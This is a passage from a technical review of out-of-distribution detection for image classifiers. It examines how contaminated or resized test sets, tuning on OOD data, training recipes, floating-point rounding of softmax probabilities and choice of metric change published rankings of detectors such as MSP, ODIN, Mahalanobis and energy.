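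Not everyone has adopted the protocol. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite version 1.5 but test their detector, ClaFR, on different datasets and with classifiers of their own choice. ClaFR measures how much of an image's features lies in the directions that the last layer uses most. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, its average AUROC is 89.32%, compared with 81.95% for the MSP. The largest gain, 16 points, is on ImageNet-O, one of the five test sets, whose images were chosen to fool the MSP. ClaFR beats the MSP by 2.1 points with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and by 0.5 points with the two swapped.

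## How the choice of test sets and tuning data changes the ranking

The choice of test sets and tuning data can create a gain, hide one or reverse a ranking of detectors. For example, ClaFR made its largest gain on ImageNet-O.

### Images picked for fooling the MSP

According to *In or Out?* by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, ImageNet-O's creators started with ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes. From the remaining images, they selected 2,000 that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes classified with high confidence.

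A test set of images that the MSP misses favors a rival score even if the rival is no better overall. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 700 of 1,000 OOD images, and their misses are unrelated. On a test set of the 300 images that A misses, A catches none and B catches 70%, or 210. The effect is weaker with ImageNet-O, because researchers usually test a different network from the one used to pick the images, and because scores based on the same logits tend to make the same mistakes. ImageNet-O can show whether a new score catches images that the MSP misses, but not how much better the score is in general.

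Researchers still use ImageNet-O. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists it beside NINCO and another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD.

### OOD images that show familiar classes

About a fifth of ImageNet-O's images also show something from an ImageNet-1K class, so they aren't OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and found the same problem in most of the sets. The table shows some of their results.

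| OOD set | Images that show an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (living things) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some test classes overlap with ImageNet-1K classes, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". Other test images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class, such as the zebras in some of the "striped" images in Textures.

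Some OOD test images contain objects from the in-distribution classes, and a classifier that recognizes these objects can score worse than one that misses them. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognizes the pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and gives it a high probability, which is counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and has a low MSP, so it is credited with detecting an OOD image.

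Contamination also limits the score any detector can reach. A detector that separated ID from OOD content perfectly would treat the contaminated images like any other ID image. On SSB-hard, it would rank 58.4% of the supposed OOD images below every ID image, and the other 41.6% no better than chance. Its AUROC would be 58.4 + 41.6/2, or about 79%. SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, so this limit may explain part of the low near-OOD scores there.

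Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and compared the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives the FPR@95 with ID images as the positives.

| OOD set | Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% |
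| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

On Places, the two detectors scored almost the same before the test data was cleaned and eight points apart afterward. In this case, the faulty data had made MSP look better than it was.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean test set. They inspected every candidate image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image that showed an object from one of those classes, and any they were unsure about. NINCO has 64 out-of-distribution classes, and its main measure is the FPR@95 averaged over them.

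They then ran the detectors on 26 classifiers. The table shows how many classifiers each detector had a lower average FPR@95 on than the MSP. The last column includes five classifiers with other kinds of pretraining.

| Detector | Trained only on ImageNet-1K (12) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K (9) | All (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Energy | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| ReAct with energy | 3 | 8 | 14 |
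| Nearest neighbors | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| ViM | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Mahalanobis | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 11 | 7 | 22 |

Energy nearly always beat the MSP on classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but nearly always did worse on classifiers without pretraining. ReAct, which does well on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, accepted 97.4% of NINCO's images as in-distribution with a different ResNet-50, while the MSP accepted 72.4%. The relative Mahalanobis distance was much more consistent. The plain Mahalanobis distance gave the best single result, an FPR@95 of 27.5% with a pretrained vision transformer, compared with 51.9% for the MSP.

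The ranking can also depend on the measure. With one pretrained transformer, DeiT3, energy had a better FPR@95 than the MSP (56.3% against 61.8%) but a worse AUROC (74.9% against 81.1%).

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the detectors on 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. They counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and both Mahalanobis distances each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and gray image. The MSP accepted none of them, but it accepted 60.5% of the images in another set.

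### Damage from resizing

CIFAR classifiers take very small images, so researchers have to shrink or crop larger photographs to use them as OOD data. Liang and colleagues made widely used resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in both. A detector can pick up this noise from simple pixel statistics without recognizing anything in the picture. One such statistic is the total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels $i$ and $j$:

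$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j \text{ neighbors}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Noise makes neighboring pixels differ more, which raises the sum.

Tack and colleagues made corrected versions of the test sets and tested detectors on both the original and corrected versions, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The table shows the AUROC in percent. The second detector uses a network that learned, without class labels, to recognize how an image had been rotated and shifted.

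| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Rotation and shift, no labels | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| MSP, classifier trained with CSI | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

The rotation-and-shift detector beats the ordinary MSP on both datasets with the faulty images, but does worse than it on both with the corrected ones. The correction also shrinks CSI's lead from 7.9 to 5.0 points on ImageNet and from 5.6 to 4.6 on LSUN.

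Some of ODIN's largest gains were on the faulty resized images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues reported that AUROC rose from 70.4% to 90.7% on resized Tiny ImageNet and from 70.6% to 91.5% on resized LSUN. ODIN also gained 13 to 14 points on cropped versions of the same datasets, which involved no resizing, so resizing noise can't explain all of the improvement.

### Settings tuned on the test data

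ODIN had another advantage in those tests, because Liang and colleagues tuned it on images from each OOD dataset. They tried 210 combinations of temperature and step size and kept the one with the lowest FPR@95. As *Generalized ODIN* points out, ODIN used a separate step size for every OOD dataset. Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

Results from the Mahalanobis paper suggest that the choice of tuning data can matter. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and their own method once on OOD images and once on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier. In one test against SVHN, switching to adversarial examples lowered ODIN's AUROC from 93.8% to 88.2% and their own method's from 97.2% to 91.8%. In another, their method lost only half a point. Both methods still beat the MSP in these tests, so tuning on OOD images accounted for only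 part of their gains.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already warned about this problem and designed a test that avoids it. The test uses three datasets:

1. The first supplies the ID images, on which the classifier trains.
2. The second supplies OOD images for choosing the detector's settings and threshold.
3. The third supplies different OOD images for the final test.

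The evaluation covered 308 combinations for each method, drawn from seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. ID and OOD images counted equally, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A network trained only to tell the first dataset from the second was almost perfect on those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third dataset. In general, the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the second dataset lost the most accuracy.

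A detector that compared raw pixels with the nearest training image was more accurate on average than the MSP, even though the MSP has only a threshold to set and so can't overfit much. ODIN did best on the larger images, but no method averaged more than 78% accuracy on them. These accuracies are not comparable with AUROCs, because they also fall when a threshold chosen on one OOD dataset is wrong for another.

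### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar and colleagues tested MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance with and without tuning on OOD data. They used a ResNet-34 throughout, with three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and seven OOD datasets. They excluded ID-OOD pairs with the same or heavily overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs.

In the untuned comparison, ODIN has a temperature of 1,000 and a step size of zero, which reduces it to the MSP with a high temperature. The Mahalanobis distance is computed from the final features, with no change to the image. In the tuned comparison, the figures are the best test results from many settings tried on each pair, so they are an upper limit.

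They also repeated all the experiments with a tenth of the training data. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 16 pairs, calculated from their results for each pair, and the number of pairs on which the MSP performed best.

| Training data | Tuned on OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | MSP beats ODIN | MSP beats Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
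| All | Yes | 88.4% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| A tenth | No | 77.2% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| A tenth | Yes | 77.2% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

No detector in the study won in every case. With all the training data, each rival beat the MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, although the paper's title might suggest that nothing beats the baseline.

Without tuning, ODIN beat the baseline 14 times, 12 of them by less than one point. It lost twice, both times with CIFAR-10 as the ID data: by 1.1 points when the OOD data was CIFAR-100 and by 6.7 points when it was photographs of celebrities' faces. The Mahalanobis distance won by between 0.1 and 7.4 points. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it lost by 2.8 points when the OOD data was CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 points when it was STL-10, a similar set of photographs.

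Tuning didn't change how often the two rival methods beat the MSP, but it made their winning margins much larger. The biggest change was on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the MSP scored 80.7% and tuning raised ODIN from 81.2% to 96.2%. Tuning didn't help either method on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 or STL-10. The best step size depended on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the step size that worked best with all the data did very badly with a tenth of it, and vice versa.

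With a tenth of the data and no tuning, the MSP beat the Mahalanobis distance on nine pairs, six of them by 5 to 15 points. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well. Although the MSP won more often, the Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher mean because it won by 29 and 27 points when SVHN was the OOD data for the two CIFAR sets.

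Tajwar and colleagues used the faulty resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, which account for six of the 16 pairs. Even without those six, the MSP beats each rival on only two of the remaining ten pairs when all the training data is used and there is no tuning.

### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues compared the MSP of a linear classifier with a distance score, the distance to the nearest training point, on two synthetic datasets. The MSP scored 0% on the first dataset and 100% on the second, while the distance score got 100% on the first and 32.5% on the second. These results show that such reversals don't depend on details of the implementation.

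In the first dataset, the two ID classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). If the decision boundary runs halfway between the classes, each class center is 5.7 units from it and the OOD center is 17.7 units away. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so every OOD point gets a higher MSP than the ID points. The distance score separates ID from OOD points perfectly, because the OOD points are about 12 units from the nearest class center, while new ID points fall among the training points.

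In the second dataset, most ID points lie on two rings of radius 2.5, centered on (−5, −5) and (8, 8). The first class also has six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The OOD points lie around (0, 0), between the rings. They are closer to the decision boundary than any ID point, so the MSP ranks them correctly. But they are only about 1.1 units from the stray points, while neighboring points on the first ring are 1.7 units apart, so a new ID point on that ring is often farther from the training data than an OOD point is.

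This failure comes from scoring by distance to the nearest point. On the same data, averaging the squared distances to each class's training points and taking the smaller average raises the AUROC from 32.5% to 100%. Averaging the squared distances over both classes lowers it to 0%.

The score that reaches 100% would fail on OOD points placed in the empty center of the second ring. Their average squared distance to that class would be 6.25, compared with about 12.5 for the ring's own members, so they would be scored as more familiar than the real members. The nearest-point score would detect them.

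Someone who knows how any imperfect score works can make it fail by choosing an OOD set of unfamiliar inputs that it rates as familiar. Anyone claiming that one detector is best therefore has to specify the ID and OOD data. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem is too broad, and suggest that researchers look for narrower settings in which one method consistently performs best.

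## Stronger classifiers and exact arithmetic improve the baseline

Another detector can also outperform the MSP without being a better method if researchers compute the MSP from a poorly trained classifier or with too little numerical precision. Both mistakes have occurred in published work, and correcting them doesn't require a new detection method.

### Accuracy and open-set detection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether a classifier that better distinguishes the known classes also better detects unknown ones. One might expect the opposite, since a strong classifier could fit the known classes so closely that it assigns everything else to them.

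They trained a small convolutional network on the standard open-set benchmarks and compared the MSP with two versions of ARPL, then one of the best methods. For each known class, ARPL learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside that class. An image counts as familiar if it lies far from at least one of these points. The stronger version, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated examples that stand in for unknown classes.

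Across benchmarks and methods, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and open-set AUROC was 0.95. Part of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between datasets, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Correlations within a single dataset are therefore more informative. The correlation was 0.93 on Tiny ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues improved the training step by step, and 0.97 for four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

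They then checked the link on ImageNet-1K with classifiers from several families. For the OOD data, they ranked other ImageNet classes by their distance from the training classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and chose the 1,000 closest as a "hard" split and the 1,000 farthest as an "easy" one. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard split and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it rose to 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining had included the classes meant to be unknown.

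OpenOOD's SSB-hard comes from the hard split. Bitterwolf and colleagues found contamination in both splits. This contamination penalizes accurate classifiers, so it may have weakened both correlations.

### Retraining the baseline

Most open-set papers quoted MSP figures from a single earlier paper, whose code trained each network for only 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues kept the same small network but trained it for 600 passes, with a better schedule for the size of the training steps and with RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images. For Tiny ImageNet, they added label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, so the recipe used no OOD data.

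The table shows how the result on Tiny ImageNet changed as they improved the recipe.

| Training | Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 passes (earlier paper) | MSP | – | 57.7% |
| 100 passes | MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| 100 passes | Maximum logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, better schedule | Maximum logit | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same with RandAugment | Maximum logit | 79.8% | 76.6% |
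| 600 passes | Maximum logit | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| The same with a gradual start | Maximum logit | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| The same with label smoothing | Maximum logit | 84.2% | 83.0% |

ARPL+CS had a published AUROC of 78.2% on this benchmark, more than 20 points above the old baseline. Training the baseline's network for 100 passes through the training data is enough to narrow that gap by 11 points.

The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, on all six benchmarks. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the network learns six of the ten classes and the other four are unknown. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the 10 or 50 unknown classes come from CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, it learns 20 of the 200 classes.

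| Benchmark | MSP, old training | MSP, new recipe | Maximum logit, new recipe | ARPL+CS, as published | ARPL+CS, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
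| Mean | 79.0 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |

With the new recipe, the maximum logit beat the best published results on four of the six benchmarks (SVHN, CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and Tiny ImageNet). ARPL+CS remained best on MNIST, and OpenHybrid remained best on CIFAR-10. But when Vaze and colleagues also applied the new recipe to ARPL+CS, it performed about as well as the maximum logit. The average difference was 0.03 points, and each method led on three benchmarks, by no more than half a point.

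OSRCI, an older method, beat the MSP by almost two points on average when both used the old training, but trailed it by six points when both used the new recipe. Vaze and colleagues couldn't reproduce OpenHybrid's published results, probably because its inventors had trained it for more than ten times as long.

### Better training or a better score

Vaze and colleagues changed both the training and the score, and the table shows the effect of each. Better training raised the MSP's mean AUROC by 13.9 points, and replacing the MSP with the maximum logit added another 1.7, so training accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. The gain from the maximum logit ranged from 0.3 points on Tiny ImageNet to 3.5 on CIFAR-10.

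However, the tie with ARPL+CS depends on the change of score. With the same training, the MSP still trails ARPL+CS by an average of 1.7 points. The experiment shows that unequal training accounted for most, but not all, of ARPL+CS's published lead over the MSP.

Vaze and colleagues explain the advantage of the maximum logit by the length of the feature vectors. Training rewards longer features on images that the network classifies correctly, the same incentive for large logits that LogitNorm removes. Long features on a doubtful image risk a large loss, so training keeps them short. Images from unknown classes tend to resemble these doubtful images, so their features tend to be short too. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, features of known and unknown classes started at similar lengths, but those of the known classes grew much more. The softmax discards part of this length information,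 but that isn't always a disadvantage. On Tiny ImageNet after 100 training passes, the MSP did slightly better than the maximum logit (51.4% against 50.7%) on a measure that combines rejecting unknown classes with labeling known ones correctly.

The maximum logit and ARPL were less evenly matched on larger images. Vaze and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and left out the generated examples because they took too much compute. The maximum logit beat ARPL by about four to five points on bird species and aircraft models, but trailed it by about one point on ImageNet.

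They also tested the maximum logit on ordinary OOD benchmarks, using a Wide ResNet trained with strong augmentation. Its mean AUROC was 95.1% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, about three points above the figure Liu and colleagues had reported for energy. But that figure came from a weaker classifier, so this comparison is also unfair, this time in favor of the simple score.

### The calibration argument

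Vaze and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for expecting accurate classifiers to be good detectors. It relies on calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the images with an MSP of $p$ receive the correct label $y$:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{MSP} = p) = p$$

The argument has three steps:

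1. With unlimited training data, the usual loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier.
2. A classifier with fewer test errors is probably closer to this minimum, so it should be better calibrated.
3. If low confidence is a reliable sign of error, it should also be a good sign of an unknown class, since every label for such an image is wrong.

The argument is weakest where it moves from known to unknown classes. Calibration describes how the classifier behaves on images like its training data, and the training loss doesn't measure its behavior on any others. A cat–dog classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give every airplane an MSP of 0.99.

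Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking even of familiar images. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and gives every image an MSP of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 50%.

### Probabilities that round to one

A well-trained classifier is often so confident that the computer can't store the difference between its top probabilities for different inputs, because each number has a limited number of bits.

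Take a classifier with two classes and two images, one with a gap of 18 between the logits and one with a gap of 20. The exact MSPs are

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-18}} \approx 1 - 1.5 \times 10^{-8} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20}} \approx 1 - 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

The second image should rank as more familiar. But in the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$, so both MSPs round to exactly 1 and the images tie. A gap of 9 is enough to produce an MSP of 1 with 16 bits, while 64 bits requires a gap of about 37.

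*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once the top probability has rounded to one, raising its logit further has no effect. Pearce and colleagues later noticed training images and OOD images that all had an MSP of exactly 1, so the detector could not rank them.

Jaeger and colleagues measured how much limited numerical precision hurts the MSP. They noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and the MSP's results fell sharply. Returning to 32 bits didn't fully solve it. The table shows how well the MSP separated correct from wrong predictions on ordinary test images. BREEDS is a dataset made from ImageNet photographs.

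| Classifier and dataset | MSPs rounded to 1 at 32 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.30% | 85.85% | 94.90% |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.65% | 88.88% | 94.35% |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 47.2% | 68.75% | 83.55% | 88.14% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 79.29% | 90.10% | 90.29% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 91.98% | 93.73% | 93.73% |

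The vision transformer labeled 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and was highly confident about most of them. At 32-bit precision, the default in most software, about four fifths of its MSPs rounded to 1, and these ties lowered its AUROC by nine points. The convolutional networks lost almost no AUROC at 32 bits, so rounding probably has little effect on OpenOOD's main results, which come from ResNets.

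Rounding can change which detector performs better. On BREEDS, the transformer's MSP had an area under the risk-coverage curve (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) of 4.56 at 32 bits and 1.89 at 64 bits. The maximum logit, which needs no softmax, scored 3.49, so it beat the MSP at 32 bits but not at 64.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax or dividing them by a temperature. A temperature of 2 would reduce the gaps of 18 and 20 to 9 and 10, giving MSPs of 0.99988 and 0.99995, which are distinguishable in 32 bits. With more than two classes, however, a temperature can change the order of the images, whereas converting to 64 bits only restores the correct order.

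Another solution is to skip the final division and rank images by the sum $\sum_{j \neq \max} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)}$, where a lower sum means a more familiar image. The ranking is the same as with the exact MSP, and computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1.

The measurements cover errors on familiar images, so they don't show how much OOD detection worsens. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the problem could affect any MSP baseline computed from a vision transformer, including those in the OOD literature.

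### When higher accuracy makes detection worse

Later studies found that a more accurate image classifier can improve detection with the MSP, depending on how the classifier gained its accuracy.

The pretrained models in torchvision are a clear counterexample. Xiong and colleagues compared the two versions of its ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test sets. The second version classifies 80.9% of images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the first. But the AUROC of the maximum logit drops from 83.0% to 72.8%, and that of ASH drops from 84.0% to 53.5%, which is close to chance. The AUROC of nearest neighbors drops by less than one point.

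To find the cause, they trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200 and added one ingredient of the newer recipe at a time. Longer training had little effect, as did changing the images without changing their labels. Label smoothing and mixup, which blends two images and their labels, caused the damage. Both discourage very high logits and lower the maximum logit by a larger proportion on ID images than on OOD images, which brings the maximum logits of the two groups closer together.

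Most of the damage is in the last layer. When Xiong and colleagues retrained only that layer, without label smoothing or mixup, the maximum logit recovered to 83.1% and accuracy stayed at 80.3%. They also designed a full training recipe that drops label smoothing and teaches the network to give blended images lower logits than ordinary ones. With this recipe, the MSP reached an AUROC of 84.8% on ImageNet-1K, about four points above the average of OpenOOD's near- and far-OOD figures for the MSP. The maximum logit had the same AUROC, so better training removed its advantage here.

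These results seem to contradict those of Vaze and colleagues, whose largest late gain on Tiny ImageNet came with label smoothing, but the settings were very different. Their network learned only 20 classes, and they used a smoothing strength of 0.9 instead of the typical 0.1. The best strength on their other five benchmarks was zero, so most of their improvement didn't depend on label smoothing.

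Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between accuracy and OOD detection on a larger scale. They evaluated 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K with different recipes. As accuracy rose, detection first improved and then declined. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for models up to the original recipe's 76.2% accuracy, −0.08 for models above it, and 0.04 for all models together.

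The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists every model. The table shows seven of them, with the AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 13.3% | 70.6% |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 3.6% | 89.1% |
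| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% |
| "D" recipe from the timm library | 80.0% | 3.0% | 83.5% |
| Torchvision's second recipe | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

Mixup and AugMix give almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by more than five points. The table is also evidence against the calibration argument. The most accurate model is by far the worst calibrated of the seven, and the timm model has a lower AUROC than the original despite being slightly better calibrated. Over all 56 models, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and the models trained on adversarial examples accounted for most of it.

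Changing the loss function gives similar results. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18s with four losses and tested them under OpenOOD's protocol. The losses included cross-entropy, the usual choice, and triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

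| ID data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |

On CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the lowest accuracy of the four losses but the highest near-OOD AUROC. On ImageNet-200, where it lowered accuracy by more than 18 points, detection was clearly worse. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to detection when the differences are small and a better one when they are large, although on CIFAR-100 even an eight-point drop left far-OOD detection unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because Genç and colleagues scored the triplet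 networks by distance to the nearest training image and the cross-entropy networks by the entropy of their probabilities. Cross-entropy was the most consistent choice overall.

### Wrong labels and misclassified images

Accuracy helps the MSP partly through simple arithmetic. The AUROC is an average over ID images, so it splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \, A_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

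Here $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, and the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs for separating OOD images from correctly and wrongly classified ID images, respectively. Krumpl and colleagues found averages of 90.7% and 67.7% for the MSP. If these stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would raise the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%, only because fewer ID images would be misclassified. For nearest neighbors, the two averages were 89.1% and 84.0%, so accuracy affects the overall AUROC much less.

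Detection also gets worse when the classifier is trained on wrong labels. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund ran 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels, either artificial or from real annotators. With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points. When each detector was used with its best classifier, real annotation errors at this rate lowered the AUROC of the MSP from 91.3% to 85.2% and that of nearest neighbors from 93.6% to 90.1%.

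Of the 20 detectors, the MSP's performance correlated most strongly with classifier accuracy. Yet its median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was only about 50%, and more accurate classifiers were no better at this. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that the advice to improve the classifier overlooks this weakness. Krumpl and colleagues report a higher figure, 67.7%, for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so the MSP may not always do this poorly.

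Better training also doesn't generally put the MSP ahead of other detectors. Averaged over the 56 models, it ranked in the lower part of the 21 detectors, while SCALE, a relative of ASH, ranked first. However, SCALE, ASH and ReAct had their best or nearly their best results on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. The combination of detector and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 7% for the choice of detector alone, so a new training recipe can change the ranking.

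## What detectors respond to: errors, new classes or changes of style

Most papers on OOD detection present it as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but Jaeger and colleagues object that these papers test how well a detector separates one dataset from another. The two tasks can conflict on images of familiar classes. To catch mistakes, a detector should flag a blurry photograph of a dog if the classifier labels it "cat", but not if the classifier labels it "dog". A test that scores the detector only on whether the photograph is ID or OOD treats both cases the same. People can also disagree about how much blur makes a photograph OOD, though they would agree that "cat" is the wrong label.

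A detector's score may drop because the classifier is making an error, the image shows a new class, or the image merely looks unusual. Most benchmarks mix these causes, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them the detector responds to.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of images that a detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images that the classifier labels wrongly. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

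Suppose a detector ranks five images from most to least familiar, and the classifier is wrong about the third and the fifth.

| Images accepted | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |

The average risk is 19.7%. Jaeger and colleagues multiply the AURC by 1,000, which makes this 197. A better detector that put both errors at the bottom of the ranking would lower it to 130. A better classifier that labeled the fifth image correctly, with the ranking unchanged, would lower it to 157.

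Jaeger and colleagues want a measure that counts both effects because many methods change the classifier as well as the score. Their example is ConfidNet, a small network attached to a trained classifier. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and this prediction serves as the confidence score. ConfidNet's inventors reported that it detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, averages the probabilities and takes the highest. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 runs per image:

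| Dataset | Method | AUROC for errors | Accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.2% | 94.3% | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 94.5% | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 88.9% | 73.3% | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 87.5% | 75.5% | 67.0 |

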